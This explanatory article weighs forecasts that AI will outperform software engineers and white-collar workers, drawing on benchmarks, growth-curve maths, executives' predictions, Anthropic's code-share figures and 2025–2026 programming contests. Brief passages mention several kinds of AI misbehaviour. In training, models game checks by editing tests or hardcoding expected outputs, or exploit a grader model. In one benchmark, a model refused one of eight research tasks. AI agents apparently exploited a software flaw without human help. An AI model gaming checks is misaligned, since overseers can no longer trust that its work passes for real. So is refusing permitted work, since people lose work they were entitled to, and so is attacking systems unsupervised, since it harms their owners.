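# Will AI Outperform All Software Engineers, and Then All White-Collar Workers? Timelines and the Case for a Slower Curve

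## What outperforming every software engineer would mean

AI models that produce text can also write computer code, and since about 2025 companies have sold versions that work on whole software projects with little supervision. The heads of several AI companies predict that these systems will soon do everything software engineers do, and that other white-collar work, meaning professional and office work that people can do at a computer, will follow within a year or two. Critics reply that progress will level off first, or that gains on tests do not carry over to real work. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because people use "outperform" to mean different achievements.

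### What engineers do, and how an agent works

Writing code takes up less of a software engineer's job than outsiders tend to assume. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the past working week. Meetings and other communication took about 12% of the time, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing colleagues' code 5%. Other activities included writing tests, monitoring running systems, security work, customer support tickets and mentoring. The exact shares deserve little weight because only 8% of the developers invited gave complete answers, all of them worked for one company, and a security push there may have changed how they spent that week.

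They also depend heavily on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI coding assistants, cites other research that puts coding above 60% of working time when debugging, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and similar work are included. If a tool did the coding instantly and changed nothing else, an engineer who codes for 11% of the week would get through the same work 1.12 times as fast, and one who codes for 60% of the week would get through it 2.5 times as fast.

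In a 2026 interview for *The End of the Coder?* in Communications of the ACM, James Ivers of Carnegie Mellon University distinguishes coders from software engineers. Coders work within a design or a ticket that someone else wrote. Engineers talk to the people who want the software, find out what it should do and decide what to build first. Ivers expects AI to displace coders much more readily than engineers.

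The systems in question are agents, which are AI models that use tools, such as a code editor and a terminal for running commands, to work through a task in many steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model sends it the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds.

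In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent told to "fix the failing tests" might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. When a long job fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, the program condenses the history into a summary, and instructions from early in the job can get lost. Agents can partly compensate by keeping notes in files.

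### Four thresholds

"AI outperforms software engineers" can mean any of four things, and years could separate them.

| Threshold | In software engineering | In other white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the average professional on set tasks | An agent fixes a given bug or builds a specified feature better than a typical engineer | A model drafts a given contract or spreadsheet better than a typical lawyer or analyst |
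| Beating the best professional on set tasks | No engineer does better on the same tasks | No specialist does better on the same assignments |
| Doing the whole job at lower cost | AI turns a vague request into working software and maintains it for years, for less than engineers cost | AI also handles the client, the missing information and the follow-up, for less than the staff cost |
| Firms no longer wanting the profession | Companies stop employing engineers, even to direct agents | Companies stop employing people in the occupation, even to supervise or sign off |

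AI models can succeed on set tasks well before they have much effect on the economy. OpenAI built the GDPval test from real job tasks across the US economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that models matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, while the economic effects stayed muted.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar series of steps in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. First, AI writes 90% of the lines of code, which Amodei called a very weak criterion, and then it writes all of them. Next, it does 90% and finally 100% of the tasks engineers do today, including setting up computers and writing memos. Amodei said that even then, engineers could move on to managing the AI. A further step, which he expects to happen, is a 90% fall in demand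 for engineers.

Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, estimates that changing a milestone's definition can double or triple the median forecast among people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Cotra defines three milestones by what would happen to a sector if either the humans or the AI disappeared. At "adequacy", AI alone could keep the work moving, however slowly. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt more than losing all the humans. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left, as in chess, where a human partner is now a hindrance. The "Automated Coder" milestone that some forecasters use, at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, is a form of parity. Parity is a much lower bar than it sounds, because a company could reach it while its engineers were still well worth their salaries.

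What a model can do (capability) is different from what firms hand over to it (automation), and both are different from how many people firms employ afterwards. Amodei attributes the lag between capability and automation to legal reviews, security permissions and old software that somebody has to rewrite. Patel countered that companies hire humans all the time, which is slow and risky, while an AI can read a firm's entire message archive in minutes, so slow adoption may be a sign that the AI cannot yet do the work. He seems right, at least about the whole job, because if engineers must spend months fitting an AI into a company, the AI has not taken over all of their work.

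Automating tasks does not determine what happens to jobs either. When AI takes over one part of a job, the person spends more time on whatever is still hard. Epoch AI says that if AI wrote better interview questions for its podcast than the staff, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation. Firms also choose what to do with the savings. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that they can do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources. When a resource becomes cheaper to use and total use of it rises, economists call this the Jevons paradox. Fortune points out that such growth need not help the people whose tasks disappear. A boom in legal services would be good for partners at large firms but would do little for the junior lawyers who used to review documents.

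Software firms were already reporting both patterns in early 2026. In *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026), Atlassian's chief technology officer describes teams whose engineers write no code by hand. These teams are not necessarily getting smaller, the officer says, but they produce up to five times as much. About 20 other engineering leaders told Orosz that their teams were shrinking. A company with smaller teams can still employ as many engineers if it runs more teams.

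### Why coding came early

A main reason AI succeeded early at coding is that a program can check the result quickly and automatically, for example by running tests. Tasks that can be checked this way are called verifiable. AI companies use them for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out the method. For each question the model produced 16 answers, and fixed rules gave each answer a reward. In mathematics the rule compared the final answer with the known one. In competitive programming, a compiler and a set of test cases did the checking. The training algorithm then compared each reward *r*ᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

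*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Nobody had to write out model solutions or grade the reasoning. During training, the first version's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

At that time DeepSeek had done little of this on full software projects, because running the checks took too long. Others have since scaled it up. *GLM-5* (February 2026), a report on the Chinese model of that name, describes more than 10,000 practice environments built from real software issues. By November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, described training on nearly a million tasks across software, mathematics, web search and other fields, with over 100 million attempts in four weeks. For many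 of the software tasks, agents took a past change to a real project, restored the code as it stood before the change, and wrote a program that had to reject the old code and accept the new. Scores kept rising as Reflection added computing power, with no sign of a plateau.

A model can pass a check without doing the work by editing the tests or writing the expected outputs into the code. Reflection therefore had another AI model inspect the solutions that passed, and updated that model's instructions during the run as new tricks turned up.

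Checkability also helps once the agent is at work, because it can test its own code and correct its mistakes. As the software developer Simon Willison (2026) put it, "I feel like programmers have it easy." Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates this advantage using the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. At a 50% success rate, the estimated horizon is around 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on the standard tests of the evaluation group METR. That estimate is one researcher's judgment from March 2026 and rests partly on private experiments. The same researcher finds that models' taste and judgment improve substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents.

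Sources differ on how far this will carry over to work that no program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* is cautious because writing, for example, has no reliable automatic reward, and a model graded by another model tends to find ways to exploit the grader. Amodei is almost certain that skills will transfer, and says that Anthropic already sees it happening. Reflection's run offers some support, since Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the training included any search tasks. But obscure facts are easy to check, so the result is better evidence of transfer between verifiable skills than of transfer to work such as choosing a legal strategy.

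The problem also arises inside software engineering. Patel doubted that mastering verifiable tasks would be enough to automate the profession, since engineers also write long memos about where a product should go. Amodei answered that writing such memos is part of running a company, though he counted design documents as engineering work. AI will meet a narrow definition of the job sooner than a broad one.

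### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most evidence about the speed of progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Researchers want to run benchmarks quickly and often, so they favour clean, self-contained tasks over the messy ones that fill much of a working week. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months. A saturated benchmark no longer distinguishes between models because they solve nearly all of its tasks.

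Their remedy was to stitch many benchmarks together. The research group Epoch AI uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch estimates all three from models' scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks. With enough overlap, it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

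Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can make the same advance look very different. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope. The ECI has no maximum, while scores on every benchmark flatten as they approach 100%, even if AI keeps improving. A flat line on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that AI has slowed down. The ECI also has weaknesses. Developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a model that is good at everything can have the same ECI as one that is excellent at code and poor at the rest.

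### Why early data cannot show where a curve will flatten

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles at regular intervals:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the starting value and d the doubling time. With a doubling time of six months, a model that can handle one-hour tasks today would handle 4-hour tasks after a year and 64-hour tasks after three.

The usual picture of a slowdown is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K:

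h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))

The time t₀ is the inflection point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth starts to slow. Long before t₀, the term e^(−r(t−t₀)) is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters, and without the 1 the logistic becomes K · e^(r(t−t₀)), an exponential with doubling time d = ln 2 / r. Dividing the logistic by this exponential gives exactly 1 − h/K, so the logistic falls short of the exponential by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached.

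| Logistic, as share of ceiling | Matching exponential, as share of ceiling | Shortfall | Position relative to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 1% | 6.6 doubling times before |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10% | 3.2 doubling times before |
| 25% | 33.3% | 25% | 1.6 doubling times before |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | at the inflection point |
| 90% | 900% | 90% | 3.2 doubling times after |

If AI levels off at tasks of 1,000 hours and its early doubling time is six months, a pure exponential would have reached 111 hours by the time models reach 100. The inflection point would then be only 19 months away, but measurements of AI are seldom precise enough to detect that gap. Ho and colleagues could estimate the yearly growth of their capability score only to within about a fifth either way. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 10%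 shortfall in the horizon would amount to less than one point.

A trend that still looks exponential can have a ceiling, and estimates of that ceiling from the early part of the curve can be wrong by a wide margin. For software engineers, the height of the ceiling matters more than whether it exists. If it is well above the hardest work they do, AI will outperform them before its progress visibly slows.

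## The dates that AI company leaders have given

Several AI company leaders have predicted when AI will reach these thresholds, often in live interviews where they qualified the prediction a sentence later and headlines omitted the qualification. Their exact wording matters because the same speaker has given dates for different thresholds at different times.

### Five predictions

Dario Amodei made the best-known prediction on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year. Programmers would still decide what the software should do, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but gave no date.

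At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. A few weeks later, in the interview with Patel, he gave "one or two years" for end-to-end coding. Together, the two forecasts range from July 2026 to early 2028.

Boris Cherny runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In January 2026, he wrote that Claude had produced "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, and all of his own for more than two months, including 49 sets of changes in two days (Fortune, 2026). In a podcast interview that February, he predicted that the job title "software engineer" would start to disappear that year.

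The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would automate most tasks in white-collar work, such as law, accounting and project management, within 12 to 18 months.

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, made the broadest prediction. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) quotes a post of 31 August 2026 in which Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027, excluding only work that involves "shaping atoms". *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that three weeks later he extended the claim to all fields and the date to the end of 2027 or 2028.

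| Prediction | Threshold it concerns | Window closes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code, then essentially all | None of the four | September 2025 for 90%, March 2026 for essentially all | Anthropic reported over 90% of its own code for September 2026 |
| Amodei, January 2026: most or all of engineers' work | Doing the whole job, with no condition on cost | January 2027 | "Most" is arguable at Anthropic; nothing published supports "all" |
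| Cherny, February 2026: the job title starts to go | Firms no longer wanting the profession, though a new title need not mean fewer jobs | End of 2026 | Anthropic still reports its output per engineer |
| Suleyman, February 2026: most white-collar tasks | Matching the average professional on set tasks | August 2027 | Open |
| Musk, August 2026: anything digital | Beating the best professional, in all computer work | End of 2027 | Open |

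The deadline for the Davos prediction is a month away. In September, Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research and development it had measured, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That work includes a great deal of software engineering, along with other tasks, and Anthropic has strong reasons to be among the first places where AI does the whole job.

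### How the 90% prediction turned out

The March 2025 prediction is the easiest to check, because its dates have passed and Anthropic has published figures. In October 2025, a month after the six-month window closed, Amodei told a conference audience that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When the interviewer pressed him, he said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". The Hans India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code* quotes both remarks.

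Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed even that. Drawing on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the shared codebase, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. With single-use scripts included, the share was probably closer to 90% than 50%.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published the following June, measured Claude's share of merged lines at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The conflict with Cherny's "pretty much 100%" four months earlier is smaller than it seems, because the method missed some of Claude's lines and the remainder included code that ordinary programs generate automatically. People may therefore have typed far less than 20% of the lines.

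Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic did not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a batch of edits. It also did not say how much of the code went into use without human changes.

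The prediction came true at Anthropic, but how late depends on what is counted. If one-off scripts are included, it may have been roughly on time. By the published figures for the shared codebase, Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026, eight to twelve months after the predicted window closed. In October 2025, the Redwood author guessed that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. That was closer than Amodei's 3 to 6 months, but still slightly early if measured by merged lines. These figures cover only Anthropic's code. Amodei did not limit his original prediction to Anthropic, and it was much less accurate as a claim about all professional software.

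### Why share of code is not share of the job

At the October 2025 conference, Amodei said that engineers who handed 90% of the code to AI could focus on the remaining 10% and become "10 times more productive". That would be true only if writing code were the whole job. Based on the previous section's two estimates of the share of time engineers spend coding, handing over 90% of that work would make an engineer only 1.1 or 2.2 times as fast, even if checking the AI's code took no time.

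AI's share of code can also rise without AI taking over any of the work engineers already do. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and an agent adds 900 lines of tests, dashboards and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write. AI's share is then 90%, though the engineer writes as much as before. Redwood's author expected this effect to be large, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce, and guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

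Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the other 10% would still be more than 4.5 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review are surely not typing that much. Either most of the remaining 10% was also generated automatically, or the 90% and 45-fold figures count different things.

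The multiple also rose suspiciously fast, from 8 in the second quarter to 45. Anthropic said even the 8 was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Part of the increase may be real, since Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. But the earlier figure was for the typical engineer, while the later one was an average, which a few people running many agents could raise substantially.

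Estimates of the actual speed-up are much lower. In early 2026, when Cherny was already reporting nearly 100% AI-written code, Amodei told Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. One reason is that engineers must review what the agents write, and Anthropic says this has become a new bottleneck.

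Patel compared this to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. For decades, compilers have written nearly all the code that computers run, and nobody concludes that they replaced programmers. Amodei agreed. The share of lines written by AI does reflect some ability to code, because an agent that could not produce acceptable code would never reach 90%. But it cannot measure progress towards doing the whole job beyond 100%, when most of an engineer's work could still remain.

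### The reasons behind the dates

Amodei's longest-standing reason for his forecast is extrapolation. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that models in 2019 could barely write a coherent paragraph, yet people who extended the trend foresaw that within five years models would help with programming and earn billions of dollars. He said that if the trend continued for two to four more years, models would match Nobel laureates in many fields and be able to do any remote job. He was 70 or 80% confident of this and allowed that progress might stop within months. The record deserves some weight, since sceptics spent those years predicting obstacles that did not appear, but early data cannot rule out a later ceiling.

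Amodei's main argument at Davos rested on a feedback loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build models that are better at both. He said that AI cannot easily speed up some parts of the loop, including chip manufacturing and training runs, but he still found it hard to see the process taking more than a few years.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a longer timeline on the same stage. He kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He argued that much of natural science lacks the quick checks that help AI with coding and mathematics, since testing a prediction in chemistry may require an experiment. He also thought models might lack one or two ingredients, such as the ability to come up with the right question.

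The prediction that AI will move from coding to other office work has the least support. Patel asked when an AI could replace a video editor who has spent six months learning what the audience and the host like. Amodei said one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing". A model that could operate a computer well would study past episodes, the edit history and viewers' reactions, and ask the staff questions. Scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in about 15 months.

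Patel replied that models already did a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but that he could not coach them to improve as he would an employee. Coding agents avoid much of this difficulty because a codebase is a written record of nearly everything they need to know. Many offices keep no such record, and what a good editor knows about a host's taste may never have been written down. This seems the best reason to expect a longer gap between engineers and everyone else than the leaders predict. Amodei expects longer context windows and learning on the job to close the gap, and said there was a good chance that learning on the job would be solved within a year or two.

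Musk gave almost no argument. He wrote the post in an exchange about AI agents that appeared to have exploited a serious software flaw without human help. Breaking into a computer is one of the easiest tasks to check, because the attacker either gets in or does not, so success at it is weak evidence of how AI will do at work that nobody can check quickly.

### The argument from commercial interest

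People who sell AI gain when others believe it is about to become much more capable. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering, at an assumed price of $74 a share. The company also has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, which it can pay for only if revenue keeps growing very quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the feedback loop as the core of the business plan. The forecast that AI will soon build AI is therefore also the case for buying the shares, and the 90% figure also serves as advertising for Claude Code.

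Self-interest has clearly influenced some of these statements. Redwood's author concluded from the "absolutely true" episode that Amodei's offhand remarks deserve little trust unless something more precise supports them, even on a matter as simple as who writes Anthropic's code. By that standard, the prospectus is better evidence than an interview, because US law makes companies liable for material misstatements in a prospectus. It is still weaker evidence than an audit, since Anthropic acknowledges in it that no third party has verified several of its operating figures. The law also does not require companies to choose informative measures.

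But commercial interest cannot explain the particular dates. Hassabis also runs a company that sells AI, and he puts even odds on the end of the decade. OpenAI aims to automate AI research by March 2028 but warns that the date may be quite wrong. The leaders also say things that don't help sales. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Amodei called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Such warnings could make a product sound powerful, but few companies advertise by asking for limits on what they make.

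Leaders also have information that outsiders lack, because they use models before release and can see how often their own engineers have to step in. This information is most useful for predicting the next few months and their own company's progress, and much less useful for predicting how fast an insurer or a law firm will change. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 scoring of AI forecasts is consistent with this, as company leaders were slightly too optimistic and most other groups expected progress to be slower than it was.

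A company's spending is harder to fake than its leaders' predictions, and Anthropic's spending allowed for slower growth than its chief executive's hunch suggested. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if it expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a year or two. Amodei answered that data centres take one or two years to build, and that a company that bought for tenfold yearly growth and got fivefold would go bankrupt. He was confident about the technology but much less sure when the revenue would follow, perhaps one or two years later and conceivably five.

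### Anthropic's written forecast

In March 2025, Anthropic also gave a date, writing in a post about its recommendations to the White House science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, found that the company had been less definite elsewhere. In the submission itself, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or early 2027, and Amodei had allowed, in the essay that the post cited, that they might take much longer.

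Redwood's author made the forecast checkable by specifying that powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research and development, all remote scientific work in most individual companies, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast would be wrong if AI plainly could do none of these by the start of July 2027. The author gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

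The author then worked backwards from March 2027 to set out the milestones Anthropic should expect. AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September, and would automate virtually all their work by December. The author, however, expected progress to be three to four times slower, with the 1.8-times speedup arriving around December 2026.

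Progress since then has fallen between the two paths. In March 2026 the median of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, but even half the median estimate would have met the step for that month. The author had also extended METR's trend to a time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, and by June METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The December step had not been met by October, when Anthropic's prospectus described engineers as still directing and reviewing work.

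Reaching it would not have shown whether the forecast was right either. Redwood's author estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on other research work and computing power. The author thought one to four years might pass between automating engineering at AI companies and building an AI that can do nearly any remote job.

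## Programming contests and other direct comparisons with experts

Programming contests are the closest thing to a fair comparison between AI models and the world's best human programmers. Both get the same problems and deadline, and a computer scores the answers. The results are relevant to the second threshold, beating the best professional on set tasks, although many of the human contestants are students who have never held a software job.

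### The 2025 finals

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for school students. In 2025, contestants worked alone on six problems over two days, for five hours each day. Each problem was worth 100 points, divided among subtasks so that a slow or partial solution could still earn points, and contestants could submit up to 50 solutions per problem. OpenAI's system ranked sixth, behind five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder (2025). It combined several general-purpose models, none trained specially for the contest. A year earlier, OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal.

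At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. The 2025 finals had 12 problems, and a solution counted only if it passed every hidden test. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the contest archive CPHOF. OpenAI's entry solved all 12, which would have been enough for first place, according to The Decoder. GPT-5 solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no university team solved (Breuer, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, 2025).

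A human won the third contest, the heuristic division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals. AtCoder, a Japanese company, brings about a dozen of the best competitive programmers to Tokyo each year for the finals. In the heuristic division, they compete to write the highest-scoring program for a single optimisation problem that is too hard to solve perfectly. In 2025 they had ten hours. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who had once worked at OpenAI, narrowly beat OpenAI's model, which came second, as heise online reported in *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). GovTech gave the margin as about 9.5%.

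| Contest | Format | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Individuals, 6 problems, two five-hour sessions | OpenAI sixth | NVIDIA's system outscored every human, unofficially |
| ICPC World Finals | Teams of three, 12 problems in 2025, five hours | OpenAI's score would have placed first | Not held yet |
| AtCoder heuristic final | Individuals, 1 problem, ten hours in 2025 and two days in 2026 | OpenAI second to a human | OpenAI first |
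| AtCoder algorithm final | Individuals, 5 problems and seven hours in 2026 | OpenAI did not compete | OpenAI first |

### The 2026 finals

The human lead in heuristic contests was short-lived. Before the next finals, an agent from Sakana AI won an open AtCoder contest against 804 human participants, using about $1,300 of computing.

In July 2026 AtCoder ran both divisions of its finals as matches between people and an OpenAI agent. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists a prize of 600,000 yen for any human who beat the AI and finished first, but nobody won it. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won even though the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Dębiak guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the agent's score.

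Contestants in the algorithm division must find exact solutions to mathematical problems. OpenAI's agent solved all five and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved the third or fifth problem. The agent had typically finished earlier contests within an hour, but here it took about three hours to solve the fourth problem and longer for the fifth. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company could not have solved most of the set. OpenAI sponsored the event, but there is little reason to doubt the result on that account because a computer did the scoring.

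At the IOI in August, Xu Qiwen, a student from Nanjing, came first among nearly 400 contestants with 498.27 points out of 600, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). During the contest, a team at NVIDIA ran its own system on the same problems, with the same time limits and no internet. It scored 535.4, according to Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues' *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). The organisers did not supervise the run, and it did not count in the rankings.

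That system relied heavily on trial and error. For each problem, the model wrote 200 candidate programs, and software grouped similar ones together and submitted ten different ones. The judge returned a score for each subtask, and the model used the scores and its best programs so far to write the next batch. Five rounds used up the 50 submissions, and in the last round the model wrote 1,000 candidates. At its peak, the run used 760 of NVIDIA's GPUs, the chips that run AI models. On the 2025 problems, the version that competed averaged about 317 points in a single attempt, far below the gold-medal line of 438. When the team later repeated the 2026 contest five times with the standard procedure, the average was 522 and the worst run scored 495, just below Xu. The model therefore had a small advantage over the best human, but it depended on far more computing power than a contestant's laptop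 provides.

Within three months, ordinary commercial models no longer needed that help. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), updated in late October, tested models on 18 problems from three years of the contest, using a general-purpose coding agent. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%, costing $5 to $7 per test. The agents could write and run their own tests but did not see their scores before submitting a final answer. The organisers released the 2026 problems after the developers had trained these models, so memorised solutions cannot explain the perfect scores on that year's set.

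The 2026 ICPC World Finals have not taken place. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as 15–20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists the finals for April 2027.

No human won any of the three 2026 finals for which an AI result exists. In the neighbouring field of computer security, the best human team at a November 2025 hacking contest solved more challenges than the best AI team, though the AI teams were faster, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. But that result is about a year old, and the AtCoder heuristic final went from a narrow human win to a decisive AI win in the same length of time.

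The IOI record is the most useful of these comparisons for judging the shape of the curve. AI ranked in the middle of the field in 2024, placed sixth in 2025, and outperformed the winner in 2026. If progress on this kind of problem has a ceiling, it is above the best human contestants, but the contest is now too saturated to show how far above.

### TasteVal: designing experiments

Contest problems take hours or days, and somebody usually knows how to solve them, whereas in research nobody knows in advance which idea will work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, including choosing training data, training small language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. In an example problem written for the paper but not used in the comparison, the task is to select the best 500 million tokens (word fragments)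 of training text from a messy pool of 5 billion in nine languages.

They wanted to measure what they call experimental taste, which is skill at deciding what to try next and what to conclude from the results, separately from coding. The person or model being tested, called the "Researcher", described each experiment in words. The same coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code for every Researcher, ran the experiment and reported the numbers without offering advice. Each Researcher had 40 hours on a single GPU, to be used within 120 hours of real time.

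The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field first, but was not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

Efficiency here means GPU time. For each run, the authors took the lower of the two final scores, *s*, and compared how long each side needed to reach it:

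compute multiplier = (expert's GPU hours to reach *s*) / (model's GPU hours to reach *s*)

The weaker side counts as having used all 40 hours. If the model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never reaches that score, and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Each model was run six times per task, and the results were combined with a geometric mean. Weak models fall too far below the experts for this method to work, so older models were compared with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, and the results were then converted to the human scale.

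| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result, best expert = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. The interval around that estimate is wide because there are only eight tasks, one of which the model refused to do, and multipliers differ enormously between tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also scored above the experts, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better. "Best expert" means the best of about three people per task, a lower standard than the best researcher in the world. But an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282 and an average expert run $9,123, so a lab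 could run the model about 32 times for the price of one expert run.

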